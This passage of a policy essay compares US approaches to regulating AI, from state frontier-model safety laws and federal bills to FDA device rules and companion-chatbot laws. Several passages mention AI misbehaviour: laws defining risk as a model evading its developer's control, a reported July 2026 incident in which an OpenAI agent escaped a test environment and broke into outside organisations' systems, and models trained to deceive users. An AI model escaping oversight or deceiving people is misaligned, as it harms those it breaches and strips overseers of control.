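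| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

None of these laws sets a maximum level of risk or lets the state stop a dangerous release. Each developer chooses its own thresholds, as under the EU's Code of Practice, and breaks the law if it ignores them. A cautious company might therefore promise less than it intends to do. The fines are also small relative to these companies' revenue, so bad publicity is probably a stronger deterrent. OpenAI's revenue, for example, was about $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $1 million every 13 minutes.

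Neither California nor New York has a clear way to check that a developer follows its own framework, according to the law firm Akerman. Illinois tries to fix this with audits. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor can read unredacted documents, must have no financial interest in the developer and can't be paid based on the result. But the auditor mainly judges whether the developer has complied with the Act, which includes following its own framework, so a developer with a weak framework could pass every year.

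Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws together as a de facto national standard because developers will offer the same models in these states as everywhere else. That seems right for published documents, since people in Texas can also read a framework posted online for Californians.

### More than 50 people in a single incident

The three laws share a definition of catastrophic risk. It is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model, or the model's use, will contribute materially to "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people", or to property damage of more than $1 billion. The harm has to arise "from a single incident" in which the model does one of the following:

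- gives "expert-level assistance" to someone making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evades "the control of its frontier developer or user".

Adam Raine's death would not meet this definition even if everything his parents allege is true, because only one person died. If a chatbot contributed to 60 suicides in a year, a lawyer might argue that they were a single incident because one faulty update caused them all. But the chatbot would also have to have done one of the three things on the list, and encouraging suicide doesn't fit any of them well. California treats it as a separate crime from murder. Dependence, flattery and bad health advice fit the definition even less.

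The duty to report incidents is slightly wider. A "critical safety incident" includes "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury", so one death can trigger the duty. The laws don't define loss of control. A family could argue that a chatbot was out of its developer's control once its safeguards failed in a long conversation. However, the other incidents on the list involve catastrophic harm, tampering with a model's weights or a model that deceives its developer, which suggests that legislators meant something more like a runaway system.

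The same focus limits other parts of the laws. SB 53 prohibits false statements about catastrophic risk, but not false statements about whether a chatbot is safe for children, which the state attorneys general accuse OpenAI of making. Its whistleblower rules protect an employee who warns of a possible bioweapon, but one who warns that a chatbot is making teenagers dependent would have to rely on other laws.

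Legislators deliberately focused SB 53 on catastrophes. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) notes that the law concentrates on these rather than on more immediate problems such as bias, misinformation and privacy. SB 53 also leaves duties under other laws in place, so OpenAI can't answer the Raines' lawsuit by showing that it published a good framework.

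The legislature opens SB 53 by citing AI's potential benefits, including advances in medicine, and stating that policy should balance them against the risks. The duties in the bill include no such balancing, so a company must still file any required report on biological weapons even if its model has also helped design a drug.

### Federal bills and the threat to state laws

Congress can override, or "preempt", state laws, and SB 53 includes a provision that it gives way if that happens. The federal government "has actively opposed" state attempts to regulate frontier AI, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. But an executive order can't repeal a state law, so the administration needs a court ruling or an act of Congress.

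The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft from June 2026, proposed blocking some state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the clause focused on laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. SB 53 and the two laws that imitate it would have been the obvious targets, while a law about how chatbots treat children would have been more likely to survive. A state could therefore have protected some of its rules by writing them to apply to deployments.

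In return, large developers would have had to publish safety frameworks, much as they already do in California. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the campaign group Alliance for Secure AI, thought this was a bad bargain. According to ArcaMax, he told reporters that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts" and that states had done far more for child safety and consumers.

In July two of the same politicians, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, backed the FRONTIER Act. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes duties that increase with the developer's size, including independent audits, and uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules. In September, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of those 11 bills had reached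 the House floor. That same week, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their own bill, according to Solender (2026) in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.

By early December there were three major proposals, which Transformer compares in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, a power none of the three states has. One is a revised FRONTIER Act. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

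None of the three would override stronger state laws, so Congress poses less of a threat to those laws for now. That could change quickly, since the FRONTIER Act had a different approach in July. Illinois has also prepared for a weaker federal law. It will let developers follow a federal standard instead of SB 315 only if that standard requires equally strict independent audits.

The federal proposals also mainly concern frontier models and may not protect chatbot users much more than the state laws do. The SAFE AI Act, for example, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. That wording fits an AI agent that breaks into a stranger's computer better than a chatbot that harms its user.

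### Why regulate the model or its developer

A model that can help someone design a virus has this ability in every product built on it. The products may have different filters, but the ability is in the model's parameters, and a thief who copies the parameters gets it without any filters. A regulator of companion apps or medical software would have no particular reason to test for it. It makes more sense for the developer to test the model once, before building or selling any of the products.

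AI systems can be dangerous before they become products. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent, running on two of the company's models, escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of several outside organisations, including the AI platform Hugging Face. One of the models was an internal prototype, and OpenAI had deliberately left safeguards off for the test, according to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Rules for consumer chatbots or laboratory tools would not have applied, because the models weren't serving consumers or laboratories at the time.

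SB 53 may not have required OpenAI to report the break-in either. Without deaths, injuries or a billion dollars in damage, the break-in would count as a critical safety incident only if a model had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, in a way that made a catastrophe materially more likely. That is a strange gap in a law about losing control of AI, and legislators could close it by requiring reports of near misses.

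Ball and Ramakrishnan add that users are badly placed to deal with some of these risks. If training has taught a model to deceive people, the companies and individuals who use it will generally be unable to detect this, and may be the ones deceived. Requiring them to use the model responsibly would achieve very little.

Correcting the model also corrects every product that runs on it. OpenAI took about a day to replace its flattering version of GPT-4o for everyone. If the fault had been in hundreds of separate apps, regulators would have had to find each developer and persuade them to fix it. But a correction that reaches every product can also remove something that some users need, such as the knowledge of viruses that vaccine researchers use.

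This kind of regulation is practical because it would cover few companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan count five to ten American firms at the frontier. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five frontier labs and suggests that, with so few, government assessments could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. But the agency would need enough staff to keep up with every release, because a backlog would either delay useful products or let them through unexamined.

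The best reason to act early is that some harms can't be repaired. The threat of a lawsuit deters a company only up to the amount it can pay. The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated in 2020 that Covid-19 would cost the United States about $16 trillion. OpenAI's recent valuation of $1.25 trillion is less than 8% of that. A company that contributed to a similar pandemic would go bankrupt long before it compensated everyone, and compensation can't reverse a death. This argument doesn't apply to most consumer harms, which a company can usually afford to compensate and often stop once it learns of them. It does apply to individual deaths, but a rule with a threshold of 50 deaths does nothing to prevent those.

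### Broad rules with little in them

Wang and colleagues think that a general-purpose model is usually the wrong thing to regulate. One law can cover several task-specific systems if they pose the same risk. For example, it can require fairness from both software that ranks job applicants and software that scores loans, because both can discriminate. The harms from a general-purpose model vary more with its use. A children's story it writes might be unsuitable for a child, a contract it drafts might include an invented legal precedent, and code it produces might let in a hacker. A single rule for the model can't address what makes each of these harmful.

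The features the uses share are technical, such as the amount of computation used in training. Wang and colleagues consider training compute a poor guide to most harms. They worry that a compute threshold could also cover harmless work such as climate modelling, but the three state laws avoid this by applying only to models designed for general use.

A technical rule can also encourage companies to change their methods without reducing the danger. Wang and colleagues compare this with European rules on genetically modified crops, which targeted one way of altering DNA. Seed companies turned to chemicals and radiation, which cause random mutations and may be at least as risky. Similarly, an AI developer near the threshold might use less computation to train its model and more to answer questions with it.

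They also doubt that anyone can learn enough by testing a model outside its context. A test of the model alone leaves out the people who use it, its instructions and the organisation around it. They criticise SB 1047 because it would have required developers to assess a model's potential for critical harm before anyone knew how people would use it.

This objection is much stronger for loneliness than for biological weapons. If experts with full access to a model can't get useful help with a virus from it, that is reasonably good evidence about what terrorists could do with it, at least until someone finds a better way to prompt it. No comparable test could show whether the model will make people lonely. Researchers would have to follow users of a released product for months, and the results could differ between a homework helper and a romantic companion.

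Wang and colleagues conclude that rules for general-purpose models tend to be broad in scope but shallow in substance. The state laws fit this description quite well, since they cover a model in all its uses and mainly require documents. The complaint that there is no shared purpose is less convincing here, because preventing mass deaths is a clear purpose however people use the model. But legislators achieved that clarity by leaving out nearly everything that happens to ordinary chatbot users. If they added loneliness, misinformation and bad medical advice to SB 53, the law would lack a shared purpose, as Wang and colleagues describe.

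### When a technical threshold makes sense

Wang and colleagues don't reject technical thresholds entirely. They would accept a rule based on a technology's properties if it met three conditions:

1. Rules about uses and consequences are demonstrably impractical for dealing with the risk.
2. The risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology and how it is configured.
3. The rule does more good than harm.

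Biological weapons are the main example of a risk that might qualify. The harm would be severe and irreversible, and punishing someone afterwards would be too late. But the first condition is hard to meet, because an attacker who has designed a virus still needs materials, equipment and practical skill to release it. Governments can secure laboratories, license researchers who handle dangerous organisms, and require companies to screen DNA orders. If those controls worked perfectly, a rule about AI models would add little.

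Laboratory safeguards don't work perfectly, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that AI could weaken them, for instance by finding a way to make a weapon from materials that nobody controls. It seems sensible to have safeguards in the model and in the laboratory, since either could fail. The third condition limits how strict the rule on models should be. A company with $500 million in revenue can afford to publish a safety framework, so SB 53 doesn't have to prevent many disasters to be worthwhile. A ban on models that understand virology would need a much stronger justification, because vaccine researchers would lose a useful tool.

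Dependence on chatbots does not meet the first condition, because a legislature can write rules for companion products directly. It probably doesn't meet the second either if the technical property is training compute, since a small model can be just as hard to stop talking to as a large one.

A different kind of technical rule might still protect individuals. Wang and colleagues suggest requiring image generators to have filters against sexual images of real people made without their consent. The harm to the victim is immediate and hard to undo, and it comes from a specific ability of the software. This rule wouldn't need a compute threshold or a minimum of 50 victims. It also wouldn't restrict radiologists or chemists, who don't need the ability that the filter blocks.

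### Regulating the company

In a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating companies based on the characteristics of the company rather than those of any one of its models. As an illustration, they suggest covering any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development for general-purpose AI. The company would then have duties covering its models, staff, security and internal experiments.

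Some proponents of regulating the developer argue that AI developers are more like banks than drug makers. Under American law, regulators can approve a drug as a product because it changes little after it leaves the factory. They supervise the bank itself because its products change all the time and a failure anywhere in the bank can make a safe product dangerous.

The proposal to base rules on a developer's research spending avoids some difficult questions about compute. A regulator measuring compute would have to decide whether to count computation wasted when a training run fails halfway and restarts from a saved copy, and computation used to make artificial training data. If a model keeps learning while people use it, training may never end. States could handle these cases differently, so a model might be covered in one state but not in its neighbour. Accountants also disagree about what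 counts as research spending, but they have much more experience with that question.

Compute thresholds can also miss capable models. The month Newsom vetoed SB 1047, OpenAI released o1, which was trained to reason at length before answering, and a smaller version, o1-mini. The smaller model beat many leading models at mathematics and coding, but Ball and Ramakrishnan think SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered it. A system might also run hundreds of small models together, each well below the threshold. A rule that applied to the company would cover all these models.

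Not all the dangers come from a single model. A company might have a very capable agent that can't provide information about making pathogens, and an older, weaker model that can. Each could look acceptable when tested alone, but together they might be dangerous. An employee might also sabotage the company's safety systems, or sell a new, secret training method to a foreign government. The state laws already address some of these dangers, because they require frameworks to cover internal use and the security of unreleased weights. They don't require frameworks to cover the theft of a training method.

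SB 53 requires a report when a developer releases a new or "substantially modified" model, and developers can argue about whether an update is substantial. Regular disclosures would avoid this dispute. Under the Carnegie proposal, a company could have to report at fixed intervals on any major new capabilities it had found, and also before any decision likely to greatly increase its models' abilities, whether or not it called the result a new model.

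The choice of trigger affects which companies are covered. Suppose a start-up spends $2 billion on training and has no customers yet. Under the three state laws, it would be a frontier developer once it passed 10²⁶ operations, but without revenue it wouldn't be a large one, so it wouldn't have to publish a safety framework. The $1 billion spending test would cover it. A company could try to avoid the test by splitting its spending among subsidiaries, but courts and bank regulators already have ways of treating related companies as one, and there are so few frontier developers that the split would be easy to spot.

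A more serious objection is that dangerous abilities may spread to companies that spend far less. Training methods improve and developers publish capable models for anyone to download, so a group with a modest budget might eventually have a model that can help to make a weapon. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they have no very good answer to this, but they would rather spend heavily on making essential infrastructure harder to attack than strictly limit who may possess powerful models. Such limits would threaten personal liberty and might not work without other countries' cooperation. SB 53 has the same weakness, and the law itself states that smaller developers might one day need rules too.

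The proposal also leaves open what companies should have to do, so a government could adopt its trigger and still have weak rules. Ball and Ramakrishnan list options ranging from publishing information to constant inspection like that at nuclear power plants, and they say they might disagree with each other about which is best.

They are more critical of rules about uses, partly because so many people would have to follow them. Their example is HB 1709, a Texas bill that would have required a risk management plan and an impact assessment for AI systems that affect decisions about jobs, loans and other important matters. They argue that the bill defined these decisions so broadly that a business might have needed both documents just to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement. That is a good argument against a badly drafted bill, but a rule requiring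 companion apps to check users' ages would affect far fewer businesses and be much easier to follow.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal is meant to address the new risks of the most advanced systems, and they accept that other uses of AI may need separate laws. A companion app with a few million users could run on another company's model, spend almost nothing on research and stay far below the $1 billion threshold. The model's supplier might be covered, but a duty to guard against bioweapons and sabotage wouldn't require it to check how the app treats teenage users.

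## Rules that apply to each deployment

A deployment-level rule can cover a companion app that is too small to fall under the frontier laws, without also covering a laboratory tool built on the same model. In the United States, such rules come mainly from the FDA (which regulates medical devices as well as drugs), consumer protection law, and a rapidly growing set of state chatbot laws. They work worst for general assistants, which people use as doctors and companions even though companies don't sell them as either.

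### The case for regulating use

The investment firm a16z is one of the best-known advocates of this approach. Perault (2025) makes the firm's case by analogy in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*. No single law governs how companies build computers, but someone who commits a crime with a computer is liable for it. In the 1990s, lawmakers held people responsible for how they used web pages and email, but put no burdens on the technical protocols that carry them. The law also punishes a person who attacks someone with a hammer, but not the company that made the hammer.

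Perault argues that AI needs few new laws, because fraud committed with a chatbot is already illegal. A law about the mathematics of training wouldn't make the criminal any more liable, but it would burden start-ups that can't afford dozens of lawyers. Perault would rather focus on enforcement, for instance by giving prosecutors technical training and helping agencies share information.

The firm has an obvious interest because it invests in AI companies. In 2023 it led a funding round for Character.AI, the companion app that Megan Garcia later sued. But people with no such stake also favour regulating use. *The US Must Prioritize Use-Case AI Regulation* (Diallo, 2023) compares software that recommends investments with software that recommends social media posts. The two may work in similar ways, but a securities regulator understands the first and a consumer protection agency understands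 the second. Old laws can also apply to new technology. In 2023 the US consumer finance regulator used a decades-old fair lending law to require lenders to explain credit refusals that came from an algorithm.

Perault's examples are fraud, civil rights violations and intimate images shared without consent. In each, one person uses AI to wrong another, and the law can hold that person liable. When a chatbot makes a lonely user dependent on it, the user is harmed and there is no criminal to prosecute. The hammer comparison also fails here, because a chatbot company, unlike a hammer maker, runs its product every time somebody uses it. For these harms, regulating use has to mean regulating the company that offers the product.

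(The worry about start-ups was reasonable in early 2025, but the state laws passed since then reserve most of their duties for developers with more than $500 million in revenue.)

### How the FDA decides what is a medical device

The FDA's authority over software depends on its intended use. A product is generally a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent a disease. The agency "does not regulate GenAI as such; it regulates medical devices", according to a passage quoted in Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). (Innolitics is a consultancy that helps companies get devices through the FDA.)

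Congress removed some software from the definition of a medical device in 2016, and the FDA revised its guidance on two of these exclusions in January 2026. One of the two, described in FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), covers software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and has nothing to do with diagnosing or treating a disease. A chatbot could qualify if its maker says it helps people unwind at bedtime, but the same chatbot would probably be a device if its maker says it treats insomnia.

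The other exclusion is for software that helps health professionals make decisions. Under FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the software must meet four conditions:

- it doesn't analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart trace;
- it works with medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines;
- it gives its recommendations to a health professional;
- it lets that professional check the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't have to rely on it.

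A program that suggests a drug to a doctor can therefore avoid regulation as a device, but one that suggests the same drug directly to a patient can't use this exclusion, because the patient is unlikely to notice a mistake.

The January revisions loosened both policies somewhat. Danzis and Dworkin (2026) explain in *What FDA Guidance Means For The Future Of Health Software* that a wearable sensor can now estimate blood pressure and still count as a wellness product if its maker avoids medical claims. The FDA had previously treated such products as devices because of what they measured. In the revisions, the agency also said it would generally not act against decision-support software that gives a doctor one recommendation instead of a list, if only one is clinically appropriate.

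People disagree about how much this matters. *Medical AI safety research must be ramped up now*, a 2026 opinion article in STAT, warned that many generative AI tools could now reach clinics without any FDA review. Danzis and Dworkin, lawyers at a firm with a medical device practice, call the changes "more measured than some had anticipated". They also note that neither document directly addresses medical chatbots, for clinicians or for consumers.

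Intended use gives the FDA a definite claim to test, but it also lets a company influence a product's legal status through how it describes the product. In the same month as the new guidance, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which tailors its answers to a user's health information. OpenAI said the product was not intended for diagnosis or treatment.

### Two questions about risk

In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper about medical devices that use generative AI. It lists ideas and 26 questions, and companies don't have to follow any of it. On the web page for FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the agency says that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance, and that it leaves open whether existing law would permit these ideas. The paper drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Formal policy could still be years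 away. The FDA published a similar paper on AI devices in 2019 and took years to produce the main guidance, according to the law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) proposes that reviewers assess how independently the software acts and how badly a wrong answer could hurt someone. It lists four levels of independence, in which the software gives information, directs the user towards an action, acts under a clinician's supervision, or acts entirely alone. The consequences of an error range from limited to severe. Risk rises with both independence and severity, and the FDA would ask for more evidence at higher risk.

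Innolitics reports some of the paper's examples. Suggesting hydrocortisone for a poison ivy rash is low risk. Telling someone whether their chest pain needs a trip to the emergency department or how to adjust their insulin is high risk, even though the software only gives advice. For software that acts on its own, prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection would be less risky than starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

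This framework fits chatbots better than the old categories do. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains that an answer can direct action without using words like "should", and that adding "talk to your doctor" may not make it less directive. The FDA would also consider how a conversation might develop, since one that begins with general facts about diabetes can end with instructions. It would count excessive caution as a fault too, because a chatbot that sends everyone with a headache to hospital wastes doctors' time, frightens people and leads them to ignore it.

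However, the framework applies only to software that is already a device. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby whose members include model developers, supports the two questions, but in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) it asks the agency not to extend the word "device" to tools outside the legal definition. So a disclaimer about intended use could help a general chatbot stay unregulated, even though the FDA might disregard a disclaimer in a regulated app.

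### Testing the finished product

Under the proposals, the FDA would evaluate "the final user-facing device" and "not the foundation model standing alone" (paper quoted in Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*). This is close to a pure deployment-level rule. Two apps built on one model would each need their own evidence, since one might have a less careful system prompt than the other.

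No company can test every sentence a patient might type, so the FDA's idea is to assess the software more like a medical board assesses a doctor, by testing a set of skills and then observing how it performs in realistic conditions. The tests would include recognising emergencies, admitting uncertainty, calculating doses and keeping to the product's purpose when a user tries to manipulate the software. The developer might then run the software silently alongside real care, have clinicians judge its answers to real cases, or hold a clinical trial, which only some devices would need.

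The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale if the company monitored it closely afterwards. There is a good statistical reason for this. Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer once in every 10,000 conversations. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) If a company tests N independent conversations before release, its chance of seeing at least one dangerous answer is

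P = 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ᴺ

If one conversation in 10,000 produces a dangerous answer, a company that runs 3,000 test conversations has only about a 26% chance of seeing at least one, so it would probably miss the problem. At 100,000 conversations a week, the released product would give about ten dangerous answers a week, which is enough to learn from if someone notices them.

But someone has to notice the errors. If clinicians reviewed 500 randomly chosen conversations a week, they would find a dangerous answer about once every 20 weeks, by which time patients would have received about 200 such answers. Random checks are a weak safeguard against rare errors unless the company also flags suspicious conversations and gives patients an easy way to report harm.

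Innolitics strongly favours shifting the burden this way, partly because studies before launch can bankrupt a small company. Lenz is more sceptical that it will happen, because the FDA has offered similar trades for other devices but, in her experience, has been reluctant to follow through.

### A confidential file on the model

A company that builds a medical app on somebody else's model may know little about how the developer trained it or when it will change. The FDA suggests that the developer voluntarily submit a confidential file describing the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, its known weaknesses, its results for different groups of patients and the developer's plans for announcing updates. With the developer's permission, a company making a device could then refer to the file in its own application to the FDA, which could read the file without showing it to that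 company.

Drug regulation already works like this. Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer quoted by MedTech Dive, compares the idea to a gel capsule manufacturer that keeps its recipe secret from drug companies but discloses it to the FDA. If 20 apps used the same model, the FDA could also read one file instead of 20 incomplete descriptions.

The file would not authorise any use of the model. Each app's maker would still have to show that its own product was safe and effective, so a developer couldn't use one good file to get permission for every medical use.

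The weakness is that developers don't have to take part. According to Innolitics, the FDA acknowledges that they have "limited incentive to disclose". A developer earning billions from subscriptions may not care much about a few medical start-ups, although those start-ups could choose a rival model whose developer had filed. The file would also help the FDA more than the app's maker, who might never see the weaknesses it describes. An accurate file could also be out of date within a day if the developer updated the model without warning.

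### UpDoc and a general chatbot

The difference between a regulated deployment and an unregulated one is clearest when both get the same question. For example, a woman with type 2 diabetes whose blood sugar has been high for three mornings might ask both how much insulin to take tonight.

She might use UpDoc, an app that the FDA cleared in December 2025. According to the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*, it is available only on prescription, for adults with type 2 diabetes. Her doctor first enters a plan that includes the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, and the rule for adjusting them. She then reports her readings by voice or text, and the software calculates the dose from the plan.

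Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the plan starts at 20 units and adds two whenever the average of three morning readings is above 130, up to a maximum of 40. Her readings of 150, 160 and 170 average 160, so her dose is 22 units however she phrases the question. Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* explains that a language model handles the conversation while a fixed algorithm calculates the dose. If she mentions a symptom that the plan doesn't cover, the app locks and tells her to get medical help, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA Clears First LLM as a Medical Device* (2026).

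She could instead ask ChatGPT. It might give a sensible answer and ask a useful question that UpDoc can't, such as whether she has started taking steroids. But the answer would come from the language model, without a doctor's plan or a fixed maximum dose, and could change if she asked again. In *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025) tested two popular language models and found that both readily gave the kind of decision support that the FDA regulates as a device. Those models are now old, but newer ones are no less able to discuss insulin.

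The FDA lists advice on insulin doses as an example of high risk, but it reviews UpDoc and not ChatGPT, because only UpDoc's maker says its product manages diabetes. EU law would probably leave the same gap.

UpDoc's clearance proves less than it might appear to, because the FDA cleared the app as substantially equivalent to an older dose calculator with no conversational AI. The clearance summary lists clinical studies as "not applicable", relies on tests of the software and of whether people could use it safely, and never mentions a language model. According to the law firm McGuireWoods, UpDoc calls its app the first cleared medical software with a language model that talks to patients. In September, however, a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the FDA had not yet authorised any device enabled by generative AI. Both statements could be defensible if the FDA regards UpDoc as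 a calculator with a chatbot attached, but patients could reasonably find this confusing.

UpDoc also has permission to make certain changes without a new application, such as adding languages or new brands of insulin, as long as they leave the fixed dosing logic alone. A general assistant's developer can replace the whole model overnight, and nobody has to check whether its insulin advice has become worse.

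Treating every chatbot that can discuss insulin as a medical device would close the gap, but it would hurt patients in the same way as in the EU. A narrower rule would apply only to specific acts, such as recommending a dose to a named patient. Developers could probably use classifiers to catch requests for a personal insulin dose, as they already do for questions about viruses, while still letting the chatbot explain how insulin works. Such a filter would rarely hinder chemists' work.

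### Consumer protection and companion chatbots

Harms like dependence fall mostly under consumer protection. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they protect children and teenagers who use their chatbots as companions. The commission asked how the companies make money from engagement, approve characters and enforce age limits, and whether they test for harm before and after release.

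These are good questions to ask the companies, which hold most of the evidence. The commission's orders covered general assistants as well as a specialised companion app, so it didn't assume that only products sold as companions could serve as them.

The commission issued the orders under a power to conduct studies that have no specific law enforcement purpose. Such an order can force a company to answer questions, but it isn't an accusation and doesn't require the company to change its chatbot. To require a change, the commission would normally have to show that the company had behaved deceptively or unfairly.

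Deception is a simpler charge than unfairness because it depends on what the company told people. Under the Federal Trade Commission Act, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, they can't reasonably avoid that injury, and benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh it.

The commission's 1980 policy statement on unfairness refers to benefits that the practice itself produces. If a company lets thirteen-year-olds into romantic role play without checking their age, the benefits of that practice might include convenience and privacy. They don't include a new medicine that the model helps chemists find, because the company could check ages and still provide that help. So the unfairness test, like the safer-design test in product liability, gives a company little room to offset harm in one use with benefits in another.

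The requirement that consumers can't reasonably avoid the injury could be harder to satisfy. A company would argue that adults can close the app. That argument is fairly good for most adults, but poor for a child or someone the product has made dependent.

### California's SB 243 and other state laws

State legislatures have moved faster than federal agencies. More than 30 states considered laws on chatbots in 2026, and 16 had passed them by the end of July, according to *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by Virginia's Joint Commission on Technology and Science, which advises the state's legislature. The report found that most of these laws deal with dependence, self-harm and delusional thinking, and that ten bills passed in other states have specific provisions for minors.

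California's SB 243, signed in October 2025, was one of the first laws on companion chatbots. As enacted, it requires the operator of a companion chatbot to tell users that they are talking to AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. The operator must also have a published procedure for responding to suicidal users, including referring them to a crisis service. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for them. People harmed can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

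These rules do not depend on training compute or research spending, so a small app with two million isolated users would have the same duties as ChatGPT.

But the duties are fairly light. A teenager who talked to a chatbot for four hours without stopping would get one reminder to take a break. The extra protections for minors apply only if the operator knows the user is a minor, which gives a careless company a reason not to find out. The law also doesn't directly limit flattery.

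### What counts as a companion

Lawmakers have to decide which chatbots such a law covers. One option is to cover only products that companies market as companions, such as Replika. This rule is clear and exempts the makers of homework helpers and office assistants. But JCOTS concluded that it is "not meaningful from a policy standpoint" to separate AI companions from other chatbots that people use for companionship. In its view, the risks come from the language model and from design features, and any chatbot that can hold an emotional conversation may pose them.

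A law limited to specialised companion apps would miss people who use a general assistant for companionship or emotional support. Adam Raine's parents say he started using ChatGPT for homework, not for companionship. JCOTS also cites a Pew Research Center survey in which 14% of American adults, or more than 35 million people, said they used chatbots for companionship or emotional support.

The finding leaves open the possibility that some chatbots are riskier than others. A product that pretends to be in love with its users and messages them when they leave could well do more harm per hour than an assistant that people sometimes confide in. JCOTS associates several features with harm, including flattery, humanlike mannerisms, attempts to prolong a conversation and weak ways of ending one. A legislature could regulate those features wherever they appear, so a plain assistant would need few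 changes compared with a manipulative companion.

California's definition depends on both what a chatbot can do and what it is used for. It covers chatbots that give humanlike responses and can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations, whatever their makers call them. It excludes those used only for purposes such as customer service, productivity or technical help. ChatGPT seems to fit the definition. A company's internal research assistant probably doesn't, though the same model might be able to talk with users about their personal problems.

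So the commission's finding is a reason to define deployments by what people can do with them, but it doesn't by itself justify regulating the model. If every product built on a model can become a companion, requiring the developer to make the model less flattering for everyone would help in many cases. But the developer can't set an age limit or a crisis procedure in the model's parameters, and a companion app could use its own system prompt to bring back some of the flattery.

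JCOTS acknowledges that it found little scientific support for a general causal link between particular features and harm across the population. It still recommends legislation, because some of the individual harms are extreme and because lawmakers who waited for conclusive evidence about social media acted too late. It wants any law to make companies disclose more about safety, and the legislature to review the law's effects afterwards. This is a sensible way to regulate under uncertainty, provided that the legislature repeals the rules that turn out to be useless.

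The White House has discouraged states from passing burdensome AI laws but made an exception for child safety, and JCOTS reports that several states concentrated on minors for this reason. JCOTS also found documented harm among adults, so duties to respond to suicidal users should apply at any age, as California's do.

### Gaps between regulators

Diallo concedes that several agencies may have authority over the same technology and that their rules may conflict or leave people with weaker protection. General chatbots make this worse, since one conversation can cover several agencies' fields and no agency is responsible for all of it.

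Mental health is probably the most worrying gap. William Agnew, an AI ethics researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told an FDA advisory committee that some commercial chatbots falsely claim to be therapists, and cited a study in which nearly a quarter of people who used language models had used them for mental health. The FDA is running a pilot scheme that lets companies collect patient data without first getting authorisation. One participant, Limbic, offers cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice. Companies that openly offer therapy join the scheme and report to a regulator, but those that offer a sympathetic companion do not.

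This gives companies a reason to stay vague. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer who spoke to MedTech Dive, said that most generative AI tools in medicine were "dancing around the FDA-regulated space" by sticking to functions that don't trigger device rules. That is a rational response to unclear rules, and some of those tools, such as ones that handle paperwork, are low risk. But if only products that make medical claims face years of scrutiny, the products with the best evidence will face the most obstacles.

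Regulators can narrow the gap by looking at how people use a product as well as how its maker describes it. Hall Render advises companies to consider realistic outputs and interactions when they decide whether their software is a device. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a group for young adults with chronic conditions, wants greater oversight of companions and chatbots whether or not companies market them for health. A sensible threshold might be evidence that many people rely on a product for a risky purpose. The developer of a general assistant could then have specific duties for that purpose without needing approval for all the others.

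### Whether rules on use reach too far

Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, thinks use-based regulation is often the heavier option, though its advocates often present it as the lighter one. A rule on frontier models affects a handful of developers, whereas a rule on uses can affect every school, clinic and employer that uses AI. Mowshowitz agreed, and predicted that regulating every use would overwhelm people with paperwork and end in universal surveillance.

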